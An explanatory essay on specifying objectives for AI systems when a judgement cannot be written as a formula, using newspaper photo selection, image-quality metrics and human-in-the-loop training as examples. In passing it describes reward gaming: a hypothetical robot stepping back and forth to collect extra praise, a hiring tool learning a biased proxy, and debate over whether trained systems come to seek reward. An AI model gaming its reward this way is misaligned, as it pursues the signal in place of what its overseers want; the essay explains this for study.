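# Specifying objectives for AI systems when the judgement cannot be written as a loss function

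## What is an objective for an AI system, and when is it hard to write down?

An AI system's objective is whatever people set it to optimise. Usually it is a number that a computer can calculate, such as the share of images a program labels wrongly or the length of a delivery route. A designer writes a formula for the number, and an algorithm adjusts the system, or searches among possible outputs, to lower or raise it. This works well when the formula captures what the designer wants. Often no such formula is available, because people make many judgements reliably without having a rule for them, such as whether an image looks fake or a research idea is worth a year's work.

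Choosing a newspaper's front-page photograph is a judgement of this sort. In *A Conversation with Philip Gefter* (Vienne, 2001), Gefter describes doing this job at The New York Times. He looked at hundreds of pictures a day and took ten or twelve to an afternoon meeting of about twenty editors. Half a dozen people stayed afterwards to settle on the final two or three. If a newspaper wanted a system to do this instead, somebody would have to tell it what makes one photograph better than another.

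### Loss, reward and proxy

A loss function is a formula that gives a number for how bad an output is. Let $x$ stand for a photograph and $y$ for the editors' verdict on it, with 1 meaning that they ran it and 0 that they did not. The system $f$ takes in $x$ and puts out its own number between 0 and 1, a prediction of the verdict. A common choice of loss, which Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, use to introduce the subject to physicists, is the squared miss, $(y - f(x))^2$. If the system gives 0.8 to a photograph that ran, the loss is 0.04. If it gives 0.6 to one that the editors turned down, the loss is 0.36. Training works on the average over $n$ past photographs:

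$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

The average loss is the sum of the losses $L$ on all past photographs, divided by the number of photographs. For the two above, it is 0.20. An algorithm called gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts each of the system's internal parameters by a small step in the direction that lowers this average. The newspaper cares about the expected loss on future photographs, but nobody can calculate that from the archive, so the average over past photographs is used as a substitute.

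Even here, designers choose the formula partly for convenience. The obvious loss counts mistakes, with 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. But that count changes in jumps, as Duarte and colleagues point out, so it gives gradient descent no direction, and designers minimise a smoother function instead.

In reinforcement learning the system acts, and a reward function scores what it does. Say the system chooses a photograph every night, and $r_t$ is the reward on night $t$. Its rule for choosing goes by the name of a policy, written $\pi$. The aim is a policy that makes this quantity large:

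$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

The objective is the total reward over $T$ nights, averaged over all the ways those nights might go if the system chooses by $\pi$. Many versions count later rewards for less than earlier ones. Because the objective sums rewards over time, waiting can raise the total. Gefter, for example, kept a picture of shoppers watching an eye operation on screens in a mall for about a year before a story came along that suited it.

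The newspaper could base the nightly reward on copies sold or clicks on its website. Either would be a proxy, a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of what they really want. The newspaper could instead train a reward model, a second system that predicts how editors would score or rank photographs, and use its predictions as the reward. A reward model is still a proxy, but a learned one. In the policy brief *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three specifications, which may differ. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, here a front page the editors would be glad of. The design specification is the proxy that goes into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system does. They also note that machine learning has advanced most on tasks where a good-enough proxy was easy to find, such as predicting the next word of a text.

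### What a program can check, and what words can carry

The picture desk might give the system's designers three requirements. The file must be under 5 MB, the photograph must show the mayor's face clearly, and it must be striking.

File size is a verifiable criterion, one that a computer program can check. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI, requires that the program almost certainly catch errors and accept correct answers. It also offers a rough test of whether a task description is complete. Two experts read the description and each write a checker, and anything that passes one checker should pass the other. "Under 5 MB" passes this test once someone specifies whether a megabyte is a million bytes or 1,048,576. A request such as "make this game more fun" fails, and the guide tells task writers to reject it.

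"Shows the mayor's face clearly" is an articulable criterion because its wording is enough for a person or a model to apply it. Face-recognition software could check part of this, but deciding whether a profile in half shadow counts as clear requires understanding the sentence. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) makes this division in training. Its rubrics (lists of stated criteria for scoring an output) tag each criterion to show how it should be checked. A program checks some criteria by comparing the answer with a known target, such as an option letter, and a language model judges the "fuzzy" ones. Every criterion has a written description, though, so such a rubric could include "striking" only as a word, and the language model would have to rely on its own interpretation of it.

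For *Visual Gatekeeping*, de Smaele, Geenen and De Cock (2017) observed the photo desk of a Flemish newspaper and interviewed five of its photo editors, who found it hard to state their criteria for choosing photographs. One said that something has to happen "either in my head, in my heart, or in my belly". This is tacit judgement, which people can make about cases without being able to state fully how they make it. The editors did name truthfulness, information and a certain serenity, and they preferred a long shot of a violent scene to a close-up. Criteria like these rule out many photographs, but the editor still has to choose among the rest.

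The choice also depended on things outside the photograph. The desk wanted a portrait picture after two landscape ones, and something quiet beside a garish advertisement. So the $x$ in the formulas above has to include the surrounding pages, and a formula that scored photographs one at a time would go wrong even if it scored each one accurately on its own.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of a judgement, such as an editor's, can be put into words. Across 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, it compares checks by program, those checks plus stated criteria, and a full model trained directly on past verdicts. The articulability gap is the part of a shared preference that the full model predicts and the stated criteria do not. In journalism, where the tasks included predicting which stories got a place on a homepage,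 the stated criteria recovered at least 85 percent of the full model's better-than-chance performance. This high share is a reason to try writing a judgement down before concluding that it cannot be put into words. But the data were all text, so the results do not show how much of a choice between photographs could be put into words.

### Why recognising can be easier than defining

An editor only has to judge the photograph in front of them, with all its details visible, and can rely on eyesight and years of experience. Someone writing a formula for that judgement has to make it work for every photograph, including ones nobody has taken yet, so they must foresee which details will matter. They also have to replace the editor's eyesight and experience with operations on pixel values.

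The same difficulty arises when the judgement isn't a matter of taste. In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, the software engineer Berry considers the instruction to return only images that contain stop signs. People understand it easily, but he argues that no specification a programmer could act on picks out all and only those images. The instruction is clear to people because they can already recognise a stop sign, and "shows the mayor's face clearly" also relies on the reader's ability to recognise what it describes.

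Berry takes what people do as correct and measures the system against it. In his example, 200 of 1,000 images contain a stop sign, and the system returns 400 images, of which 190 contain one. It has found 95 percent of the images with signs, but only 47.5 percent of the images it returned are right. That is good enough if people will check the results by hand, since they have 400 images to look through instead of 1,000. In a self-driving car, it would mean repeatedly braking for signs that aren't there. Similarly, the newspaper's system can make some bad picks if it draws up a shortlist for an editor, but not if it sends the page straight to press. So even with human recognition as the standard, somebody must still decide how bad each kind of mistake is.

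### Three difficulties that look alike

When people call an objective hard to specify, they may mean that the judge cannot state the criterion. For example, the editor cannot say what makes something "striking", but a designer can still collect the editor's verdicts and try to learn from them.

They may instead mean that the judge can state a criterion clearly but nobody can measure it. Gefter wanted his front pages to give future readers a sense of what life was like at the time. That criterion is clear, but nobody can measure it by the evening deadline. People are then tempted to substitute something they can count. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The company wanted strong candidates, but the tool learned from the résumés of people Amazon had already hired, and it came to mark down résumés with phrases such as "women's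 chess club captain". A fuller description of a strong candidate would not have helped while past hiring remained the measure, and more hiring decisions with the same bias would only have reinforced the pattern.

The judges can also introduce a stand-in. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions, whether hand-written or learned, often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. An editor who believes that faces sell newspapers will score faces highly. A system that learns from those scores may keep favouring faces even when they don't help sales.

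The remaining possibility is that judges disagree. At the Flemish paper, photo editors gave more weight to a picture's looks than news editors did, and when talk failed to settle an argument the senior person decided. Writing the standard down does not always help. Spangher and colleagues cite work on food-safety inspectors who applied one written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 percent of the time; what reduced the disagreement was inspectors reviewing each other's work, and adding rules did not. Training can hide a dispute like this. Under the squared loss, the best possible prediction is the average verdict, so a photograph that half the editors love and half hate gets the same score as one that leaves them all lukewarm. (Whether any single number can express a divided preference is a separate question.)

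One quick check that helps to tell these apart is to show an editor the same photographs again a month later. If the editor gives the same verdicts but the reasons are still vague, the criterion is unstated. If two editors are each consistent but disagree with each other, more careful wording may not reconcile them, and the newspaper has to decide whose judgement it wants. Even if editors agree consistently, their verdicts may not measure the right thing, as the hiring tool example shows.

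### What a system learns from its training signal

Suppose the newspaper solves these problems and has a loss that is low on past photographs exactly when the editors were pleased. The loss still does not determine what the trained system will pursue. If nearly every striking photograph in the archive also had a large face near the centre, a system that responds to drama and a system that responds to large faces would earn about the same low loss. They would choose different pictures on the morning after a flood, when the best one is of an empty street.

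Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects for this sort of reason to saying that a loss or a reward "represents" a goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that the textbook description of reinforcement learning, as learning to maximise a numerical reward signal, is misleading. If a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts litter in a bin, each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as spotting litter and gripping it, but need not strengthen any computation about the button. Turner sees reward as a tool for shaping the system during training, not as an expression of how good an outcome is, and he says much the same of loss. On this view, someone who calls a loss "aligned with" striking photographs hasn't yet said what the system will learn from it or how it will behave on unfamiliar pictures.

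One objection is that training selects for systems that earn a lot of reward, and so should produce systems that aim at reward. Turner answers that evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. The comparison shows that selecting for a quantity need not produce something that pursues it, but it doesn't show how often AI training will produce systems that pursue reward. The essay is also about a particular family of training methods and doesn't cover systems that begin as language models. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did when he wrote it, partly because a language model already has the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

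Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied beneath the essay that he agreed up to a point. Learned policies are probably not purely optimisers of anything, but designers do typically use gradient descent to find policies that get a lot of reward, so the choice of signal still matters. Further training tends to correct a habit of choosing dull photographs if those choices bring a high loss, but leaves the habit alone or strengthens it if they bring a low one. Turner's account has the same consequence, since rewarding the wrong photographs will shape the system wrongly. The flood example does support his narrower warning against inferring a system's aims from its formula. A good training signal makes the right behaviour more likely, but people still have to look at what the system does with new cases.

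### Four alternatives to a written formula

A newspaper that cannot write its judgement as a formula can keep a human in the loop, with an editor making some of the judgements while the system learns or runs. It can show editors pairs of photographs, ask which is better, and train a reward model on their answers. It can use inverse optimisation to infer, from the front pages it has already printed, the cost function under which those choices would have been best. Or the editors can describe what they want as best they can and have the description applied by an AI judge, which is a language or vision-language model that scores outputs.

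## What does a formula miss when the judgement is made by eye?

Imaging engineers spent decades trying to write a visual judgement as a formula, which they need to train programs that sharpen blurred photographs, enlarge small ones or reconstruct compressed ones. People can make the judgement at a glance. Goree, in *How Should We Handle Subjective Problems in Computer Vision?*, shows two company logos that immediately look alike, though it takes some thought to work out why. Both are teal, have obtuse angles and use colour to make flat shapes look like folded ribbon. Goree argues that any list of such measurable features will leave something out.

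### Pixel error and blur

The simplest formula compares two images pixel by pixel. Let $x$ now stand for the original image, $\hat{x}$ for the program's output and $N$ for the number of pixels. Mean squared error applies the squared loss to each pixel's brightness and averages the results:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Researchers often report mean squared error (MSE) as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). *FDIR* (2026), a paper on restoring compressed images, writes PSNR as $10\log_{10}(255^2/\text{MSE})$, where 255 is the largest value a pixel can take. A smaller error gives a higher PSNR, so both measures give the same ranking of outputs for any one image.

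Suppose an image has two pixels, one white (1) and one black (0), and a damaged copy doesn't show which is which. The original is equally likely to be (1, 0) or (0, 1). A program that guesses (1, 0) has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, an average of 1. A program that guesses two grey pixels, (0.5, 0.5), is off by 0.5 on each pixel in either case, so its total squared error is always 0.5. Squared error therefore favours the grey guess, even though the original is never grey.

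Squared loss affects full-sized images in the same way as the verdicts of divided editors, which it turns into a lukewarm score. The reconstruction that minimises the expected loss is the average of all the originals that could have produced the damaged copy, weighted by how likely each one is. If a strand of hair could lie in any of twenty positions, that average is a smear. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, demonstrate this with images of handwritten digits in pure black and white. They added noise and calculated the best reconstruction by squared error, which was blurred and grey.

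Choosing the single most likely original avoids the averaging, but it made digits disappear from the reconstruction as Blau and Michaeli raised the noise. The collection of digits also included 5,400 identical blank squares, whereas every digit was slightly different, so "blank" became the most likely answer more and more often.

### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Zhou Wang and three colleagues published in 2004, is an attempt to write down some of what viewers notice. It compares small patches instead of single pixels:

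$$\text{SSIM}(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}} + C_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{\hat{x}}^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{\hat{x}}^2 + C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance (how much brightness varies within the patch), and $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ is the covariance, which is high when the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable when the other terms are close to zero. The first brackets in the numerator and denominator together compare brightness, and the second brackets compare contrast and structure. The score for a whole image is the average over its patches. As *DSSIM* (2022) explains, this score lies between −1 and 1 and equals 1 only when the images are identical.

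SSIM improves on pixel error in some cases. Brightening every pixel slightly can produce a large pixel error but leaves the contrast and structure part of SSIM unchanged, which fits the way people see a slightly brighter photograph.

SSIM helps less with the two-pixel image. If the two pixels make up one patch, a sharp guess scores 1 when it is right and almost −1 when it is wrong, while the grey guess always scores just above 0. The exact averages are $C_2/(0.5 + C_2)$ for the sharp guess and $C_2/(0.25 + C_2)$ for the grey one. Both are tiny, but the grey average is still higher, so SSIM removes nearly all of the reward for blur here without creating any reward for sharpness.

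Other faults turned up in use. *CSIM* (2024) describes findings from medical imaging in which SSIM gave high scores to misaligned images and more blur could raise the score. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) points out that the index does not specify a colour space for its input, and warns that using it as a loss can push training in the wrong direction.

### Distances between a network's features

By the mid-2010s, researchers had noticed that networks trained to name the objects in photographs were also useful for comparing images. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) tested this and introduced a measure based on it, called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity).

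LPIPS passes both images through such a network. Each layer $l$ produces a grid of positions, and at each position $(h, w)$ there is a list of numbers, $\phi^l_{hw}$, recording how strongly various patterns are present there. LPIPS scales each list to a standard length, subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each entry by a weight $w_l$, and squares and adds up the results. It then averages over the positions in a layer and sums over layers:

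$$d(x,\hat{x}) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l \odot \left(\phi^l_{hw}(x) - \phi^l_{hw}(\hat{x})\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

The weights in LPIPS come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements in which an online worker saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two altered versions, and chose the version closer to the original. Each choice took about three seconds. Some alterations were simple, such as noise, blur and shifts, and others came from neural networks or from working programs for enlarging, deblurring and colouring images. In the simplest version of LPIPS, the human choices set only the weights (1,472 for one of the networks), and the network itself stays unchanged.

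The test was how often each measure agreed with people's choices, where guessing would get 50 percent.

| Measure | All test images (%) | Outputs of working programs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel error | 63.2 | 60.3 |
| SSIM | 63.1 | 59.8 |
| Network features, no calibration | 67.0–68.9 | 62.6–65.0 |
| Network features, calibrated weights | 69.2–70.0 | 64.1–65.3 |
| Another person | 73.9 | 69.5 |

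SSIM did no better than plain pixel error, perhaps partly because the test included shifts and warps, which its designers had not built it to handle. Calibrated features closed more than half of the gap between pixel error and the human score. The human score is low because people disagree. If four out of five people prefer one version, two randomly chosen people agree 68 percent of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). A measure that always picked the majority's choice would get 80 percent on that question, so a measure can score higher than the human figure in the bottom row of the table.

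Most of the gain came from the network's earlier training on photographs. A network with random weights scored only 64.3 percent. When Zhang and colleagues trained the whole network on the human choices, the measure became more specialised. It improved on the artificial alterations but generally did not improve, and sometimes got worse, on the outputs of working programs.

### The perception-distortion tradeoff

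Blau and Michaeli proved that a better successor to LPIPS can't, in general, solve the blur problem, because being close to the original and looking real are different goals.

Distortion, in their terms, is how far outputs are from their originals on average, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})]$, where $\Delta$ can be squared error, LPIPS, SSIM turned upside down or any other measure of difference. Perceptual quality is how far the outputs look like real images, regardless of which original they came from. Blau and Michaeli define it through a guessing game. An observer sees either a real image or a program's output, with equal chances, and has to say which it is. The best possible observer is right with probability

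$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\text{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$$

The term $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between two distributions, real images and outputs. It is 0 if the program produces every kind of image exactly as often as it occurs in reality, and then the observer can only toss a coin. It is 1 if the two never overlap. The tradeoff is a curve that gives the best realism any program can reach without exceeding an average distortion of $D$ (the theorem allows almost any distance $d$ between distributions):

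$$P(D) = \min\left\{\, d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \;:\; \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})] \le D \,\right\}$$

The minimum is taken over all programs that see only the damaged copy. For the two-pixel image, a program that always answers grey has the lowest error, 0.5, but the observer can always tell its output from a real image. A program that tosses a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1) produces each image as often as it really occurs, so the observer can only guess, but its error is 1. A program that answers grey half the time and tosses the coin otherwise has an error of 0.75, and the best observer is right 75 percent of the time. With total variation as the distance, the curve is $P(D) = 2 - 2D$ for errors between 0.5 and 1.

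In general, raising the limit on distortion only adds to the programs that qualify, so the best achievable realism cannot get worse. The program with the lowest distortion usually isn't fully realistic, because many originals could have produced each damaged copy and the program gives a single best compromise among them. A particular measure may avoid this for one kind of image and one kind of damage, but Blau and Michaeli show that if the best answer is unique, an arbitrarily small change to the images or the damage can break the match between the distributions of restored and real images. If several answers tie for best, at least one of them has the wrong distribution.

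So the theorem means that minimising a distance formula can't guarantee realistic images on every restoration task, whichever formula is used. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) draws this conclusion for compression, where some had hoped that visible flaws would disappear as distance measures improved. The result holds only when the damage has destroyed information, and it doesn't make all measures equally bad. When Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs for enlarging photographs, using six distortion measures, none combined very low distortion with very high realism. But the conflict tended to be milder for measures that capture what an image shows.

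Perfect realism at most doubles the minimum squared error, and the coin-tossing program's error is exactly twice the minimum. Whether realism is worth the added error depends on the use. A radiologist needs an accurate scan, while someone restoring a holiday photograph may prefer convincing grass to a blur with less error.

The definition of perceptual quality is the weak point because it describes a whole collection of outputs rather than any one image. A program that ignored its input and returned random real photographs would get a perfect score for perceptual quality. Blau and Michaeli also leave open which distance between distributions best matches human perception. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) surveys later work that adds file size as a third quantity but still describes realism by comparing distributions.

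### A loss learned from examples

Nobody can write down the distribution of real photographs, but it is easy to collect samples from it. Adversarial training uses the samples directly. One network, the generator, produces images. A second network, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and generated images and learns to tell them apart. The generator then learns to produce images that the discriminator takes for real, the discriminator trains again on the new ones, and the two continue in turn. For restoration, designers usually combine this with a distortion measure:

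$$\ell_{\text{gen}} = \ell_{\text{distortion}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{adv}}$$

The adversarial loss $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ is high when the discriminator correctly identifies the generator's images as fake, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Nobody has to say what makes an image look fake. In the two-pixel case, the discriminator would soon learn that grey never occurs among the real images, and after that every grey output would raise the generator's loss. Blau and Michaeli trained a series of these systems on their noisy digits with $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.3. As $\lambda$ rose, the outputs became sharper but less accurate, and they stayed close to the theoretical curve.

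This loss specifies only resemblance to the examples, as far as the discriminator can detect it. Faithfulness to a particular original has to come from the other term. The loss also doesn't distinguish good examples from bad ones. If a newspaper trained a generator on its archive of front pages, it would get pictures that could pass for its front pages, with dull ones appearing about as often as they did in the archive. To get striking ones, it would have to select the examples or ask people which images they prefer, as developers do when they train reward models on votes between images.

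### How well metrics and models match viewers now

Newer image generators have made the old formulas less useful. *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares three generations of restoration programs: those that minimise pixel error, those with an adversarial loss, and diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many steps. In its examples, the diffusion models produce the most convincing buildings, faces and fur, but PSNR and SSIM give the highest scores to the smooth outputs of the first generation, and LPIPS to those of the second. Newer measures that score an image without an original do favour diffusion models, but oversharpening a picture can also raise its score. This is a position paper, with pictures chosen to illustrate its argument, but Blau and Michaeli's result would lead one to expect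 the same ordering, since a diffusion model that invents plausible fur will not put each hair where the original had it.

Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, can also judge images. In *VLIC*, Sargent, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the test that Zhang and colleagues had built for LPIPS. With no special training for the task, Gemini agreed with people 69.4 percent of the time, nearly as often as LPIPS (69.6 percent) but less often than another person did (74.0 percent). On a second set, of compressed images, LPIPS was clearly better, agreeing with people 92.3 percent of the time against Gemini's 83.8.

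Both tests are about which image is closer overall, which often has no single answer. Zhang and colleagues had already asked whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. Three of the people behind LPIPS later took this up in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026). The project collected a million judgements of which image in a set of three was the odd one out in a named respect, such as lighting, pose or background. Two people agreed 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. LPIPS scored 46.2 percent, since it gives the same answer whichever respect is named. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.4 percent, and a model that Wang and colleagues trained on the new judgements scored 64.7 percent. The large gain from naming the respect suggests that much of the older formulas' error came from leaving out which respect the viewer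 had in mind.

However, current models don't always make much use of that question. In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took 309 comparisons from computer vision papers, each with a claim by the paper's authors about which output was best on some criterion. The best of 21 models, again Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the authors on 68.6 percent, against 32.2 percent by chance. On a subset, two human raters who hadn't seen the claims agreed with 62.5 and 68.2 percent of them. But when Vu and colleagues removed the criterion and asked six of the models which output was better overall, the models kept 86 to 97 percent of their accuracy. This doesn't prove that they ignore the criterion, because the sharpest output may also be the best overall. The models' answers also changed with the order of the options, which is harder to justify. Even the most consistent model picked the same image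 in every order on only 64.7 percent of the questions.

Models do better when a question has a settled answer. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on questions about AI-generated images, such as what an image shows, whether it has visible flaws and whether it is a real photograph. Gemini 3 Pro beat the best of five human experts by about eight percentage points, although most models were closer to 60 percent accuracy. Where an answer wasn't a matter of record, at least three other annotators checked it, and the team revised ambiguous questions. This makes the test fair but leaves out the cases on which careful viewers differ. Apperceptive's *Computer vision is badly defined* criticizes the whole field for keeping to questions with one right answer so that it can measure accuracy, when much of what people see and act on has no single right answer.

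The results are patchier for impressions of that sort. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses judgements from 20 people who compared pairs of images in a darkened room, with seven renderings of each of ten scenes. Six models judged the same pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranking of the seven rendering methods by contrast correlated well with the human ranking (0.79, where 1 is a perfect match), but its ranking by colourfulness hardly did (0.11). Claude Opus 4.6 almost never changed its answer about which picture was better overall, yet it matched people's preferences less well than GPT-5.2, which changed its answer more often. These correlations are rough because there were only seven methods to rank, but they are enough to show that a model can judge consistently without seeing images as people do.

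Critiques of photographs show a similar gap. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), four AI judges compared critiques by models with critiques by people. All four usually rated those of the two strongest models as more useful to the photographer, but they rated only 13.2 percent of the pairs of model and human critiques as close in substance.

Goree also questions whose judgement all of these scores are supposed to copy. Averaging many people's votes models a typical viewer and treats differing judgements as errors. *CLPIPS* (2026) instead adjusts LPIPS to fit people's own rankings of generated images. Fitting a measure to one person avoids the averaging, but Goree points out that it may not work for anyone else and will go out of date as that person's taste changes.

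## Can people keep making the judgement while the system runs?

A person who keeps judging while the system runs can change their mind at any time. They can choose among candidates a program generates, score a system's behaviour while it learns, approve or change the decisions it proposes, or take over the cases it refers to them. These roles take very different amounts of the person's time.

### Choosing among candidates

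Someone who can't explain what they like can still point to it. *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) uses this to evolve drawings of plants. In the program, 21 numbers determine how a plant grows and branches. The screen shows 20 to 40 plants, and the user picks the one or two they like best. The program then makes a new batch for the user to pick from by copying the chosen plant's numbers with random changes. If the user picked two plants, it can take each number from one parent or the other.

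Programs of this kind normally need a formula to score each candidate, but here the user judges the candidates by eye. Acceptable plants typically took 5 to 20 generations. Abstract images, which the program generated from evolving mathematical expressions, often took at least 10 to 40 generations. Users didn't need to understand why an expression produced its image, and they generally stopped trying to.

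Evolving images for 40 generations, with 40 images in each, would mean looking at 1,600 images, and people usually tire sooner. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) cites a review that gives 10 to 20 generations as a normal session. The paper's website, also called Picbreeder, let users publish an image so that anyone else could continue evolving it. A published image had gone through about 20 generations in its last user's session, but 151 on average when its ancestors were counted. Fewer than 2 percent of the top-rated images had taken 20 generations or fewer. Users who disagreed could take the same image in different directions, so the site didn't have to average their tastes. Secretan and colleagues concede that the results were not as good as expert artists' work, and most visitors showed little interest in evolving anything.

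Most of Picbreeder's top-rated images did not have top-rated parents, so a search that kept only the top-rated images at each stage would have missed many of them. Results from Picbreeder led Woolley and Stanley to ask, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, whether setting an objective in advance has a hidden drawback.

Random changes waste many of the user's judgements. Preferential Bayesian optimisation instead keeps an estimate of what the person likes and uses it to decide what to show next. In the version by González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, every candidate $x$ has a hidden value to the person, $f(x)$, which the program never observes. If higher values are better, the chance that the person prefers $x$ to $x'$ is

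$$P(x \succ x') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(x) - f(x'))}}$$

Two equally good candidates each win half the time, and one that is better by 2 wins 88 percent of the time, so the method allows for people who sometimes contradict themselves. After each choice, the program updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of any comparison and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The model assumes that similar pairs will have similar results, so each choice also affects its predictions for pairs the person hasn't seen.

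To pick the next pair, the program draws at random one possible set of preferences that fits the person's choices so far. It takes the candidate that would do best under those preferences, which is usually close to the current favourite. It then pairs that candidate with the one whose chance of winning against it is most uncertain. This is not always the closest contest, because if the person has already shown that they like two candidates equally, asking again adds little information. In a simulation by González and colleagues, this method found a good answer within 200 comparisons, while one that treated the candidates as unrelated needed about 4,000 to almost settle on its answer.

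There are other rules for picking the pair. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) compares the current favourite with a challenger and keeps the winner. *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues, 2025) starts from a rule that shows the pair whose better member has the highest expected value, $\mathbb{E}[\max\{f(x), f(x')\}]$. Suppose the favourite is certainly worth 5, one rival is certainly worth 4.8, and another is equally likely to be worth 1 or 8. The better of the favourite and the safe rival is always worth 5, while the better of the favourite and the risky rival is equally likely to be worth 5 or 8, which averages 6.5. The program therefore shows the risky rival, even though that rival is worth only 4.5 on average.

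In *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025), Li, Liao and Holz asked 36 people to adjust landscape pictures to themes such as "warm" or "vintage". Twelve settings controlled contrast, brightness and colour. In each round, participants saw 25 versions and picked the one they preferred. The first 12 people started from scratch. They reached a version that satisfied them within 15 rounds in 77 percent of trials, and those successful trials took 9.54 rounds on average.

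For another 12 people with the same themes, the program also used the first group's choices, giving more weight to earlier users whose preferences matched the new person's. This group succeeded in 97 percent of trials, after 5.86 rounds on average. Each pick ranks one version above 24 others, so about six picks gave the program some 140 pairwise preferences. The last 12 people had themes that the first group hadn't worked on, and they needed 7.41 rounds on average. Each participant made 240 picks in about 45 minutes, so a pick took at most 11 seconds on average. Participants judged their own success, so the experiment shows that they found a version they were happy with, but not necessarily the best one available.

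Iwai and colleagues had designers judge the look of banner advertisements while a model predicted how often people would click on them. Eleven professional designers recoloured the advertisements by choosing between pairs of versions, 50 times per task. Each choice took 4.2 seconds on average, so a task needed about three and a half minutes of judging. The program favoured pairs in which both versions were likely to stay above a minimum click rate. In a preliminary study, designers' preferences had shown no positive correlation with actual clicks, so their choices alone could not be relied on to attract clicks. Most of the designers liked the arrangement, but Iwai and colleagues did not test how the finished advertisements performed.

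### Scoring behaviour during learning

When the judgement is about how a system behaves, a person can score its actions as they happen. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method for this called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A trainer watches a program play a game such as Tetris, and presses one key for good moves and another for bad ones. Let $s$ be the state of the game and $a$ a possible move. TAMER trains a model, $\hat{H}(s,a)$, to predict the trainer's feedback. After each key press, it adjusts the model to reduce the gap between the predicted and actual feedback. If the trainer presses nothing, the model stays as it is, because the trainer may have looked away. The program then makes the move with the highest predicted feedback:

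$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s,a')$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises total present and future reward, so it must work out which earlier moves led to a reward that may come much later. TAMER maximises only the feedback for the next move, because the trainer has already considered the consequences. A trainer who sees a Tetris piece leave an awkward gap can press the key for "bad" immediately, even if the gap only causes trouble ten pieces later.

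Adding up the feedback could even do harm. Suppose a trainer praises a robot for every step towards a door. A robot that maximises total praise may learn to keep stepping back and forth so that it earns more praise for approaching the door again. If it instead always takes the step with the highest predicted praise, it walks to the door. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main theoretical contribution of this line of research is the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. The paper also cites evidence that people's feedback depends on how the learner currently behaves. A trainer might praise a beginner for a move they would take for granted in a better player.

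When a system acts quickly, it is hard to tell which action a trainer's key press refers to. In one test, a simulated car that had to gather momentum to climb a hill acted about every 150 milliseconds. No trainer can respond to a single action at that speed, so TAMER spread the credit for each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

Nine people used TAMER, which learns from human feedback, to train programs to play Tetris. By the third game, the programs cleared about 66 lines per game, while the other methods in the comparison had learned little or nothing. But the best of those methods, which learned from the game's own score, eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program any further. Human feedback produced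 a decent player quickly, but the trainers could not take it beyond what they knew how to teach. The case for a human trainer is stronger when, unlike in Tetris, nobody can write a score that a program can count.

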